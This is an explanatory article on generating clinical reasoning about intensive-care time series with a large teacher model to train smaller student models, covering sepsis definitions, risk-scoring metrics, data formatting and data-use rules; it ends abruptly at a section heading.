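# Using a large language model to write clinical reasoning about intensive-care time series for training smaller models

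## Intensive-care records, language models and teacher-student training

A strong language model, the teacher, reads an intensive-care patient's record of vital signs, laboratory results and treatments and writes an analysis from several clinical angles, such as how stable the circulation is and how the patient's condition seems likely to change. Developers gather thousands of these analyses and train a much smaller language model, the student, to write the same kind of text about new patients and end it with a prediction or a treatment recommendation. A hospital could run the student on its own machines. The published system closest to this description is SepsisAgent, which recommends treatment for sepsis. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write about 100,000 training examples. They trained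 Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on these examples and then trained it in further stages with a simulator. They tested the resulting system only on past records.

### What is in an intensive-care record

Wu and colleagues print the record of one patient, a 76-year-old man. At admission, his heart rate is 64 beats a minute, his blood pressure is 108 over 59, and he has passed 600 millilitres of urine in four hours. The record also lists 26 laboratory values, from albumin to white cells. New values are added to these lines every four hours throughout his stay.

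Raw intensive-care records are lists of triples, each giving a time, a variable and a value. Monitors report heart rate around the clock, but a blood test produces a value only when someone orders it. If a record is laid out as a grid, with a row for each variable and a column for each time, most of the cells are therefore empty. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of empty cells in five public collections. The paper describes a system of the same name that scores a patient's risk and writes out the reasons.

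| Collection | Stays | Variables | Measurements per stay | Empty cells | Outcome to predict | Patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | 11,988 | 36 | 401 | 84.9% | death in hospital | 14.2% |
| P19 | 38,738 | 34 | 238 | 80.5% | sepsis within 6 hours | 4.0% |
| MIMIC-III | 21,107 | 16 | 431 | 65.5% | death in hospital | 13.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 26,070 | 96 | 341 | 98.0% | death in hospital | 13.4% |
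| eICU | 12,312 | 14 | 57 | 65.2% | death in hospital | 17.6% |

P12 and P19 come from the 2012 and 2019 prediction challenges of PhysioNet, which distributes medical data for research. MIMIC-IV covers one medical centre, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, from 2008 to 2019, and eICU covers 208 hospitals across the United States.

Projects that use the same database can handle missing measurements differently. Wu and colleagues took 20,092 stays and 42 variables from MIMIC-IV and filled every empty cell. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, averaged most vital signs within a step and carried the last laboratory value forward. Where a patient had no earlier value, they used the median of the training patients. A lactate reading in the finished table may therefore be many hours old, or it may be a median from other patients. The printed example doesn't mark which values were filled in,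 so a teacher model could base its reasoning on a test that no one ordered. Jang and colleagues avoid this by writing out only the measurements that exist.

*GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) instead represents a hospital admission as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drug orders, procedures and measurements. Written out as text, the first 24 hours averaged 4,700 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and for one patient in ten they reached 14,000 or more. None of the three systems reads the continuous traces shown on a bedside monitor.

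### Sepsis in a few terms

The international consensus Sepsis-3 defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", as quoted in the 2016 edition of *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*. Doctors grade this dysfunction with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). It gives 0 to 4 points each for blood oxygen, platelets, bilirubin, creatinine, consciousness and blood pressure, the items listed in *The impact of comorbidities and COVID-19*, a study of sepsis that begins outside hospital. A sudden rise of two points or more in a patient with an infection counts as sepsis.

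Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Vasopressors are drugs that raise MAP by tightening the blood vessels. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, so a high level is a warning of poor circulation. The 2024 edition of the Japanese guidelines defines septic shock as needing vasopressors to hold MAP at 65 or above despite enough fluid, and having a lactate level over 2 millimoles per litre. The rules that Wu and colleagues gave their teacher model are narrower because they require a MAP below 65 while on vasopressors, which excludes patients whose MAP the drugs keep at 65 or above. The 76-year-old man had a MAP of 70 and a lactate of 2.6 without any vasopressor, so he was not in septic shock under either definition.

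*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) updated SOFA for the first time in 30 years, adding new thresholds and current forms of organ support. Wu and colleagues selected SepsisAgent's training patients by the older Sepsis-3 criteria, so a hospital using the new score might select a slightly different group.

### Predicting and treating

Most of the experiments involve prediction. The model receives data from the start of a stay, often the first 48 hours, and estimates the risk that the patient will die in hospital. In P19, the task is to predict the risk of sepsis within six hours. SepsisAgent also learned to predict whether a patient would need vasopressors within the next 24 hours, and Shin and Kim also predict stays of more than seven days and readmission within 30 days. For each task, the record eventually shows what happened, so a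 researcher can mark each prediction right or wrong.

Treatment choices are harder to grade. Every four hours, SepsisAgent picks one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, from none to very high, for 25 possible combinations. Both treatments can raise blood pressure, but both can also do harm. Too much fluid, for example, may build up in the lungs. For the 76-year-old man, the system chose the highest fluid level and no vasopressor. A hospital's record can't show whether that was the right choice, because it contains only what the doctors did and how the patient fared afterwards. If the doctors gave him less fluid, nobody knows how he would have fared with more.

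### How researchers score a risk prediction

A risk model gives each patient a number between 0 and 1. Researchers check whether the numbers rank patients correctly by risk and whether they match how often the outcome occurs.

AUROC measures how well a model's scores rank patients. It is the chance that a random patient who had the outcome scores higher than a random patient who did not. Suppose two patients who died had scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three survivors had scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one death and one survivor. The scores rank every pair correctly except 0.4 against 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

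When an outcome is rare, AUROC can make a model look much better than it is. If one of 100 patients dies and four survivors score higher than that patient, the model still ranks 95 of the 99 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.96. But a doctor working down the list from the top would meet four false alarms before reaching the patient who died. AUPRC accounts for these false alarms by averaging precision, the share of true cases among the patients flagged so far, over the points at which each true case appears. Here the only true case is fifth on the list, so AUPRC is 1/5, or 0.20.

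Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the outcome's frequency, so the last column of the table above gives the baseline for each collection. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 without any special training had an AUPRC of 0.093 on P19, compared with a baseline of 0.040, although its AUROC of 0.72 sounds passable. GRU-D, a small specialised network from 2018, had an AUPRC of 0.566.

The other property is calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the outcome. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), we group the predictions into bands by risk (Jang and colleagues use ten). ECE is the average gap between the predicted and observed frequencies in the bands, weighted by the number of patients in each. Suppose 80 patients get a risk of 5% and four of them die, so the gap is 0. Another 20 get a risk of 80% but only eight (40%)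 die, so the gap is 0.40. ECE is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08.

Scores can rank patients well without being calibrated, and the reverse is also true. Halving every score leaves AUROC and AUPRC unchanged but makes calibrated risks wrong. Assigning every patient in P12 a 14.2% risk of death brings ECE to about zero, but the score is then useless for deciding whom to see first.

### What the student copies

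Training a small model on a large one's output predates today's language models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and trained the small model, or student, to match the large model's probabilities. An image-recognition network may give "BMW" by far the highest probability for a picture of one, but it still gives "garbage truck" a much higher probability than "carrot". Those small probabilities carry information about which classes resemble each other, which a label alone does not include.

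To make the small probabilities count in training, Hinton and colleagues soften them. A network first computes a raw score zᵢ for each possible answer i and then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. If the raw score for "survives" is 4 higher than the score for "dies", the probability of death is 1.8% at T = 1 and 31% at T = 5. The student is trained on the softened probabilities and then used at T = 1. On a test set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74 errors.

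*OC-Distill* (Liang, Jo and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of distillation to intensive care. It trains a teacher on vital signs together with nurses' and radiologists' notes, then trains a student with 19.3 million parameters to match the teacher's probabilities from the vital signs alone. The student outputs a number without giving reasons. In predicting deaths in hospital, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.788 for an ordinary network without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

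Rationale distillation instead trains the student to reproduce text written by the teacher. Each training example is the patient's record followed by the teacher's written reasoning and an answer. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student to make each token of the reasoning and answer more probable, given the record and the tokens before it. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) used rationales from large models as additional training material, and reported that small models then needed less data and could surpass the large model. The rationale there was a training aid that the finished student could leave out, whereas in a hospital the doctor receives it along with the answer.

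In *Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal Clinical Rationale Generation for Disease Diagnosis with Small Language Models*, Niu, Ma and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to medical notes and series of laboratory results. Very small models can learn at least the descriptive part of the task. In *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models*, Boileau, Helluy and colleagues (2025) had a large model describe 180 artificial series in three sentences each, then fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on the descriptions. The smaller model's score for naming the trend correctly rose from 0.6 to 1.0. However, the test set held only 20 series, each with one variable and no gaps, so it was far simpler than patient data.

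A student that copies a teacher's probabilities has different targets for 70% and 99%, but a written rationale conveys that difference only if its wording expresses how confident the teacher is. In the three medical systems, the teacher supplies the reasons but not the final answers. TRIAGE and GLoC-EHR train on the outcome in the record, and the supervised stages of SepsisAgent train on the doctor's decision.

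### Why a hospital might want a student

The most obvious reason to use a student model is privacy, because a hospital can run it on its own machines instead of sending pat data to an outside company for each analysis. Training still requires giving patient records to the teacher. According to Jang and colleagues, PhysioNet's data-use agreement for MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU prohibits sending the data to third-party language-model services, so they ran an open-weight teacher, Kimi K2 Thinking, on their own hardware for those three datasets. Liang and colleagues sent MIMIC notes to GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud, a method they say PhysioNet recommends.

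Cost and delay also favour a small model, though not in every comparison. Wu and colleagues paid about $0.31 per patient episode to run Gemini-3-Flash, a commercial model, with their simulator. Their own student takes 6.1 seconds per decision, which hardly matters when decisions come every four hours. Jang and colleagues measured 167 milliseconds per patient for TRIAGE on one high-end graphics processor, against nearly 12 seconds for a call to GPT-5.1. The 167 milliseconds is total time divided by the number of patients in large batches, so a single patient would wait longer. gpt-oss-120b, an open model with some 30 times as many parameters as TRIAGE, needed only 129 milliseconds on the same processor but was less accurate, with an AUPRC of 0.31 on MIMIC-III against 0.54 for TRIAGE.

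Specialised networks are faster than all of these. The ten that Jang and colleagues timed averaged under 4 milliseconds per patient, and the fastest took 0.022 milliseconds. They write no explanation, and Jang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in speed to the text that TRIAGE generates. The language model ranks patients modestly better, with a mean AUPRC of 0.574 over the five collections against 0.555 for GRU-D. A hospital that only wants to know whom to check first could reasonably choose a specialised network. The case for using the student instead depends largely on whether its written reasons are useful.

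## Choosing a teacher and giving it the patient's record

A student model learns to imitate its teacher's analyses, including any misreadings of a patient's record. Before paying for thousands of analyses, a developer needs to know whether the candidate teacher can interpret intensive-care data at all. Researchers usually check this with a zero-shot test, in which they give the model a record and a question without training it on that task, then score its answer.

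### How well untrained models read the data

Jang and colleagues tested three language models this way. Each model wrote the probability that a patient would die in hospital or, for P19, develop sepsis. The table gives their AUPRC, with random guessing and the small trained network GRU-D for comparison. GPT-5.1 has no scores for the last three collections because of the data-use rules described at the end of this section.

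| Model | P12 | P19 | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.142 | 0.040 | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.267 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.209 | 0.314 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.434 | 0.067 | 0.310 | 0.279 | 0.474 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.493 | 0.093 | – | – | – |
| GRU-D (trained) | 0.563 | 0.566 | 0.490 | 0.592 | 0.564 |

Larger models did better, but GPT-5.1 still trailed GRU-D by 0.070 on P12 and by 0.473 on P19. General medical knowledge probably helps more with predicting death, the P12 task, than with predicting sepsis, the P19 task. Any textbook explains why an unconscious patient with failing kidneys is more likely to die. The signs of sepsis six hours ahead are subtler, and GRU-D had about 31,000 labelled stays to learn them from. Some of what it learned may also reflect record-keeping rather than physiology. P19 originally included 65 stays with no usable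 measurements, and all 65 were labelled as sepsis. Jang and colleagues removed them, but a trained network can exploit fainter patterns of this kind, which are unavailable to a model that hasn't been trained on the dataset.

Part of the deficit may also come from how the models state their estimates. When gpt-oss-120b gave risks for MIMIC-III patients without reasoning first, seven values made up 75% of its answers. Patients given the same value can't be ranked against each other, even if the model detected differences between them. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) makes a more general version of this point in its title.

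In tests by Shin and Kim, asking for reasoning before the answer made the results worse. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had an average AUROC of 0.664 over three prediction tasks when it answered at once, and 0.567 when it wrote out its reasoning first. For in-hospital death alone, its AUROC fell from 0.827 to 0.678. A standard machine-learning method that only counted how often each hospital event code appeared in the record reached 0.953. The models were given lists of these codes, not vital signs or waveforms, so the size of the drop may not carry over to time series. The lower AUROC also doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad, since part of the drop could be due to risk polarisation, the collapse of graded risk scores towards 0 or 1 once a model has written its reasoning.

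Some zero-shot results are stronger. *MedJev* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 (confidence interval 0.881 to 0.960) for predicting deaths in hospital from health records, using a model trained for quick medical judgements but not for this task. Its base model scored only 0.027 lower. Models trained for the task did better on several outcomes that depend on how a hospital operates. So a modern model can rank patients well by their risk of dying, given a suitable record.

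Predicting which treatments a patient will need looks harder, which matters because SepsisAgent's teacher had to discuss whether a patient would soon require vasopressors. *Vital Trace* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.65 for four untrained models on that question. For breathing support, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.231, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so it usually rated patients who needed support as safer than those who didn't. Developers can't assume that a medical model will be the better teacher. Meditron-70B, which had extra medical training, did worse than Llama-3.3-70B on all the outcomes tested, although it also builds on an older base model.

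### The newest models tested

All these teachers are less capable than the best models of late 2026. The most recent models with published results on intensive-care records appear to be GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 94 stays from MIMIC-IV. A search in early December 2026 found no published test of a later model on intensive-care records.

Shen and colleagues asked senior intensive-care doctors to review each stay from start to finish and label 930 half-hour windows. For each window, the doctors recorded whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, which acute problems needed attention, and which actions would help or harm. Given the whole record up to each window but nothing later, GPT-5.4 named the patient's direction correctly 29% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. "Stable" was the most common of the three labels,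 so always answering "stable" would have been right at least a third of the time. The doctors knew how each stay ended, which explains some of the gap, but they agreed with each other almost perfectly on the patient's direction, so the question was well defined.

*HEARTS* (2026), a set of tests on many kinds of health time series, suggests that language models are good at calculating statistics from a signal but much weaker at finding the part that matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 out of 1 for calculating statistics, but 0.50 for locating events in the signal and 0.43 for classifying the physiological state behind it. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.88, 0.23 and 0.42 on the same tasks.

 

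A teacher can predict poorly and still be useful, because the final answers in the three medical systems come from the record. It must describe the record correctly and pick out the findings that matter, which is a different skill from predicting. Clinicians rated GPT-5.1's explanations highly even though its predictions were comparatively weak. But a teacher that can't tell whether a patient is improving will write poorly about trends, even when the record supplies the answer.

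A developer can test a teacher's descriptions directly, because a program can compute many of the facts. For their artificial series, Boileau and colleagues computed each curve's trend, noise level, and high and low points, and compared these with the teacher's sentences. The teacher agreed with the computed trend in 93% of cases and with the noise level in 95%. It contradicted the computed high and low points in 5% of cases, and the researchers replaced the sentences that were actually wrong. For a patient, the same kind of check might cover the lowest MAP of the day and when it occurred, or the number of lactate measurements.

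### Lists, plots, summaries and encoders

The format of the record also affects what the teacher can notice. Most teams write the measurements out as text. Jang and colleagues group them by variable, listing all the heart rates in time order, then all the values of the next variable. *MILM* (2026) instead sorts every observation by time and puts tags around its time, variable and value. Grouping by variable makes a trend easy to follow, while sorting by time puts a fall in blood pressure next to the drug a nurse started ten minutes later. This helps when the teacher has to explain treatment.

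Numbers are a separate problem because language models often split them into tokens inconsistently. Boileau and colleagues rescaled every value to a whole number from 00 to 99. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* describes a format that separates the digits, so that 0.33 becomes "0 3 3". Rescaling is harmless for an artificial curve, but an explanation for a doctor has to give values in their usual units, such as a lactate of 2.6 mmol/L. *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original values and units in its text for this reason.

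A record written as text also gets long when measurements are frequent. One reading every half-minute for six hours is 720 values for a single variable. *KairosVL* (2026), which concerns time series outside medicine, reports that models given long lists of numbers tended to copy out large amounts of data. They answered more accurately in every scenario tested when given a high-resolution plot of the same data, which took about 1,500 tokens. Boileau and colleagues gave their teacher both the numbers and a plot.

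The evidence for plots is weaker in intensive care. In tests by Jang and colleagues, ViTST, a trained system that reads line graphs, had a lower AUPRC than GRU-D on all five collections, by 0.02 to 0.11. Its image for a MIMIC-IV patient is 384 pixels wide and holds a 12 by 12 grid of graphs, so each variable's graph is only 32 pixels wide. *MMTClinic* (Malakar, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) added plots to text for questions about P12 patients. On multiple-choice questions about deaths, accuracy rose only from 45.3% to 46.5% for GPT-4.1-nano and from 27.4% to 28.6% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are small, old models, and some others in the same tests scored far below chance, so the result deserves little weight. Plots are also likely to help less here because an eICU patient has only about four measurements per variable, and a line drawn through them implies a smooth course between measurements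 that nobody observed.

Summaries instead remove detail. Ji and colleagues had a language model condense each 48-hour record into a short text, like a doctor's end-of-shift notes. A second model turned the text into a list of numbers for an ordinary predictor. The full record took about 25 times as many tokens as the summary. Within one hospital, the full record often gave the best predictions, but summaries did better when the predictor was used at a different hospital. A predictor trained on MIMIC data to predict deaths had an AUROC of 0.72 at another hospital with summaries, compared with 0.50 for the methods that simply fill in a grid.

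Jang and colleagues tried the same method with MedGemma, a medical model that Ji and colleagues had also used to write summaries, and got much poorer results. The method's AUPRC was lower than GRU-D's on every collection, and lower than untrained GPT-5.1's on P12. The two teams used different patient groups and sets of variables, so it is hard to tell how much the summaries contributed to the poorer results. But the loss of detail is still a problem for a teacher, because it can't cite a measurement that the summary left out.

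Shen and colleagues built ICU-Evo, a system that keeps the latest raw measurements and adds computed trends, a log of critical events, a running account of the stay and some hypotheses about the patient. GPT-5.4's five suggested problems included one from the doctors' list in 51% of windows with the full record, 60% when it retrieved only the entries that seemed relevant, and 87% with ICU-Evo. But with ICU-Evo, the share of its recommended actions that doctors had marked as dangerous rose from 30% to 47%. Better organisation helped the model find problems but didn't make its treatment advice safer, so ICU-Evo may be more suitable for a teacher that describes patients than for one that recommends drugs.

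The remaining option is a learned encoder, a network that converts the measurements into vectors a language model can take in directly. *LLM4EHR* (2026) aligns such an encoder with a language model and reports the best predictions of death among the models it compares, on both MIMIC-IV and P12. Adding a language model doesn't always improve a numerical predictor. In *LLM Plug-ins Are Not a Free Lunch for Clinical Time-Series Prediction*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) inserted a fixed layer from one of four language models into networks trained on MIMIC-III. In the network that predicted deaths best, all four layers lowered AUPRC slightly, while all four raised it for short-term deterioration. Layers from medical models were no more reliable than the others.

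Encoders don't remove the difficulty of putting a signal into words either. *Lapras* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read heart traces, sleep recordings and movement data through an encoder. It cut off the models' written reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point, then did the same with the reference reasoning used in training. By the end of the sentences that described the signal, accuracy with the model's own reasoning was 0.17 lower than with the reference reasoning on sleep data, and 0.22 lower on a set of general time-series questions. Later sentences didn't close the gap. OpenTSLM-1B, one of the models tested, was right about heart traces 71% of the time when it answered directly and 65% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

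Chen and colleagues respond by having the model do its intermediate reasoning in vectors, without writing it out. That raised OpenTSLM-1B's accuracy on heart traces to 74%, but the method doesn't suit a teacher, which must write its reasoning down. A developer also can't attach a new encoder to a commercial model that accepts only text and images. Encoders therefore suit the student better. Shin and Kim use one for the student, while their teacher works from the observed record.

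For most teachers, it is safest to start with a list of the measurements actually taken, with their times and usual units. A developer can then add computed trends or a plot and check whether the descriptions improve.

### What four-hour steps hide

Wu and colleagues chose a fixed table instead. They used four-hour steps, as the earlier system AI Clinician did, because they wanted the steps to match how often doctors revisit the treatment of a stable sepsis patient. They average vital signs and carry laboratory values forward. They also add up urine and fluids within each step and keep the highest vasopressor rate and the worst consciousness score.

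As an invented example of what these rules can do, a patient's half-hourly MAP readings in the first four hours are 78, 76, 74, 52, 50, 72, 76 and 78. The laboratory measures lactate at hours 2 and 13.

| Hours | Lowest MAP reading | MAP in the table | Lactate measured | Lactate in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 50 | 69.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 4–8 | 73 | 74.5 | none | 4.2 |
| 8–12 | 75 | 76.5 | none | 4.2 |
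| 12–16 | 77 | 78.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The patient's MAP fell to 50, below the target of 65, but the average of 69.5 looks acceptable. Suppose the doctors then started a vasopressor. Because the table keeps the highest dose, its first row shows a patient with adequate blood pressure receiving a drug to raise it. The teacher can't justify that decision with the real reason, because the fall in pressure isn't in its data. It may generate another plausible-sounding reason, and the student will then learn to recommend vasopressors on those grounds.

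The lactate column misleads in a different way. Lactate was measured only twice, but the column looks like three measurements of 4.2 followed by a sudden recovery. A teacher could reasonably write that lactate "remained high for 12 hours despite treatment", and the numbers in that sentence would match the table. But nobody tested lactate between the two measurements, so it could have started falling soon after the first.

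Shen and colleagues found that clinical actions in their MIMIC-IV stays came 22.3 minutes apart on average, or about 11 in each four-hour step, so a single row can lose much of the sequence of events. Many of these actions would have nothing to do with fluids or vasopressors, so the figure doesn't show that SepsisAgent needs shorter steps.

The choice of filling method also changes predictions. Ji and colleagues compared three simple methods on MIMIC data. For predicting death in hospital, filling gaps with the average gave an AUROC of 0.847, drawing a straight line between measurements gave 0.873, and carrying the last value forward gave 0.886. Carrying values forward is therefore sensible for a predictor, but it causes problems when a language model writes about the filled table as if every value had been measured.

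Wu and colleagues partly protect SepsisAgent's own simulator against this by giving it a mask, an extra set of inputs showing which values were missing. The printed prompt for the teacher has no equivalent. Adding one would take only a few more tokens per value, for example by writing "lactate 4.2, measured 6 hours ago" instead of "lactate 4.2". For blood pressure, the prompt could show the lowest and highest readings beside the average. A table with every cell full also hides which tests weren't done, which can be informative because doctors tend to order lactate when they're worried about a patient.

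Simple processing errors can do similar damage. Jang and colleagues found that widely used code for P12 identified patients' details by their position in the file rather than by variable name. For 207 of the 11,988 patients, measurements ended up among the personal details, and some patients had a recorded height of 1 cm. It is worth reading a few dozen finished prompts before sending any to a teacher.

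### Who may see the records and use the output

The choice of teacher also depends on where the patient data may be sent. Anyone who wants MIMIC or eICU data must promise in a signed agreement with PhysioNet not to share access "with anyone else". PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that the agreement prohibits sending the data to third parties through an online service, and strongly recommends running models locally.

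The same guidance sets conditions for researchers who use a cloud service anyway. The provider must not retain the data, train on it or let staff review it, and researchers must verify this themselves. If they can't, PhysioNet tells them not to use the service. This is less strict than the flat prohibition that Jang and colleagues describe, but a claim of "zero data retention" on a provider's website may not be enough. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* says that researchers can use local models without restriction but face limits on online services.

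Older papers may rely on PhysioNet's earlier advice. Its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service to researchers who opted out of human review. Liang and colleagues used this kind of service for OC-Distill. The 2025 guidance no longer recommends a particular platform.

Research teams have complied in several ways. Ji and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash under a special research agreement, in a closed environment that kept no data. Shin and Kim ran every model on their own servers. They plan to release their trained model only through PhysioNet, under the same access terms as MIMIC-IV, because it learned from restricted records. Jang and colleagues ran their teacher locally for the restricted collections. For one of their comparison systems, they needed a newer commercial model to write descriptions of MIMIC-IV and eICU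 variables, and they sent it only the variable names.

Using Kimi K2 as a local teacher on MIMIC-III doesn't seem to have hurt TRIAGE's results. The student's AUPRC there was 0.541, against 0.505 for the best specialised network. On P12, where GPT-5.1 was the teacher, the student scored 0.590 and the best specialised network 0.583. The datasets differ too much to compare the teachers fairly, but these results give no reason to think that a hospital must send its records away to get useful training data.

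Permission to send records to a teacher is separate from permission to train on its output. Commercial providers have commonly barred customers from using a model's output to develop competing models. A small model that writes about sepsis doesn't obviously compete with a general-purpose assistant, but whether the restriction applies depends on the wording of the terms, which differs between providers and changes over time. Open models have their own licences. A developer should settle the question under the terms in force before generating any training data, because the effects of a teacher's text are hard to remove from a student trained on it.

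## Asking the teacher for several clinical readings of one patient

A teacher given only the instruction "analyse this patient" may write at length about blood pressure without mentioning the kidneys. Wu and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4.1 three instructions about the same patient at the same moment and joined the answers into one training text for the student.

### SepsisAgent's three instructions

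The prompt starts with the patient's age, sex, vital signs and laboratory values. It then gives five rules that Wu and colleagues adapted from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. The teacher must treat sepsis as an emergency, give at least a low level of fluid in the first three hours if the tissues seem short of blood, start or increase a vasopressor if MAP stays below 65 after fluid, aim for a MAP of 65 rather than a higher one, and apply a set definition of septic shock. After the rules, the prompt gives the doctor's actual decision, which the teacher's reasoning must lead to, and then the task, with a warning not to invent symptoms.

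Shortening the guidelines changed their meaning in one place. The guidelines recommend at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient, but the prompt requires only a "low" level. SepsisAgent's levels are percentiles of the doses in the records, and Wu and colleagues do not give the cut-offs in millilitres, so a teacher could follow the rule and still recommend far less fluid than the guidelines do.

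| Instruction | What the teacher has to cover |
|---|---|
| State analysis | blood pressure and heart rate; perfusion (how well blood reaches the tissues), judged from lactate and urine; whether the patient meets the definition of septic shock |
| Patient dynamics | whether the patient is getting worse; the need for vasopressors within 24 hours; the risk of dying in hospital |
| Decision making | one level of vasopressor and one of fluid, with reasons |

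In symbols, S is the patient's record, g the guideline rules, a* the doctor's action and qₖ one of the three instructions. The teacher's response to that instruction is

rₖ = Teacher(S, g, a*, qₖ), for k = analysis, dynamics, decision.

Only qₖ changes from one response to the next. (The published formula has a second q where g belongs, evidently a misprint.) A fixed template then joins the responses into a single text y, which the student learns to write:

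y = template(r_analysis, r_dynamics, r_decision)

Every example therefore begins with an analysis containing the assessment and the forecasts, followed by a decision that ends with a line giving the two treatment levels. The wording is not fixed. Wu and colleagues told the teacher to cite specific values and to write "as a doctor thinks" rather than fill in a form.

It isn't clear whether the teacher's later prompts include its earlier answers. The formula doesn't include them, which suggests three separate requests. But Wu and colleagues also tell the teacher to choose the drug levels "based on the analysis", which makes sense only if the prompt contains one. With separate requests, the three answers may contradict each other. If the prompt for the decision includes the teacher's state analysis, the answers will be more consistent, but any mistake in the analysis will also carry over into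 the decision.

The forecasts may be the teacher's own guesses, because the formula supplies the doctor's action but not what later happened to the patient. Wu and colleagues describe them as supervised prediction tasks, which normally means that the training data include the true outcomes. The *Vital Trace* results showed that untrained models are poor at predicting vasopressor need. In some cases the doctor's action reveals the answer, because a patient whose doctor is starting a vasopressor now will need one within 24 hours. The patient-dynamics instruction, as printed, also leaves out death, and in the printed example the finished student comments on the risk of death within 90 days rather than in hospital. Anyone copying this procedure should name one outcome and compare the teacher's forecasts with the record before training on them.

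### One patient, three answers

The following patient is an invented 68-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg and has sepsis from pneumonia. She received 2.5 litres of fluid in the first eight hours and little since. The table gives the highest dose of noradrenaline, the usual first vasopressor, in each time step.

| Hours | MAP (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Urine (mL in 4 hours) | Noradrenaline (µg/kg/min) |
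|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 58 | 4.1 | 160 | 0 |
| 4–8 | 63 | 3.4 | 140 | 0.05 |
| 8–12 | 66 | not measured | 120 | 0.10 |
| 12–16 | 67 | 2.6 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 16–20 | 66 | not measured | 80 | 0.22 |
| 20–24 | 67 | 2.3 | 60 | 0.30 |

A good state analysis from the teacher at hour 24 gives the MAP of 67 together with the noradrenaline dose that maintains it, since 67 on a dose of 0.30 is much worse than 67 without a drug. It also includes the lactate, which is still above 2, and converts the urine output into a rate of about 0.2 mL per kilogram per hour, well below the 0.5 that doctors commonly use as a lower limit. The patient needs a vasopressor to keep her MAP above 65 even after receiving fluid, so she is in septic shock by the 2024 Japanese guidelines, although the narrower definition in SepsisAgent's prompt excludes her.

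For patient dynamics, the teacher has to compare the rows. Her MAP has been steady since hour 8, but since then the noradrenaline dose has tripled and urine output has halved. Lactate has improved, though most of the fall came early. A careful answer is that her circulation and kidneys are getting worse despite her steady blood pressure, and that her risk of death is raised. Asking whether she will need a vasopressor within 24 hours reveals almost nothing here, because she is already on one. It would be more useful to ask whether her dose will rise.

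For decision making, a reasonable answer is to continue noradrenaline at its current level, hold the MAP at 65, and give little fluid, because 2.5 litres haven't restored her urine output and more could collect in her lungs. The teacher should also name a finding that would change this advice, such as a test showing that more fluid would still increase her heart's output. A doctor would probably also look for an untreated source of infection, but SepsisAgent's answer format allows only two drug levels.

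Suppose the teacher writes in the state analysis that "blood pressure is at target and lactate is nearly normal", and under patient dynamics that "the patient is deteriorating". Every number behind both statements is right, but the first could justify reducing the noradrenaline and the second is a reason not to. If the template only places these answers side by side, the student learns to write both and then pick a treatment without explaining the choice. It would be better for the template to require a sentence explaining which finding counts for more and why.

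Wu and colleagues give a real case with a similar conflict. The patient's MAP had just fallen from 81 to 60 after treatment with a vasopressor and very high levels of fluid, but lactate was only 1.5, down from 3.9 a day earlier. The blood pressure suggests the patient needs more treatment, whereas the lactate suggests the tissues are getting enough blood. However, lactate was also 1.5 at the previous step, when the MAP was 81. SepsisAgent's tables carry old laboratory values forward, so the later 1.5 may have been measured before the MAP fell, which would make the conflict an artifact of the table.

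### Dividing by outcome

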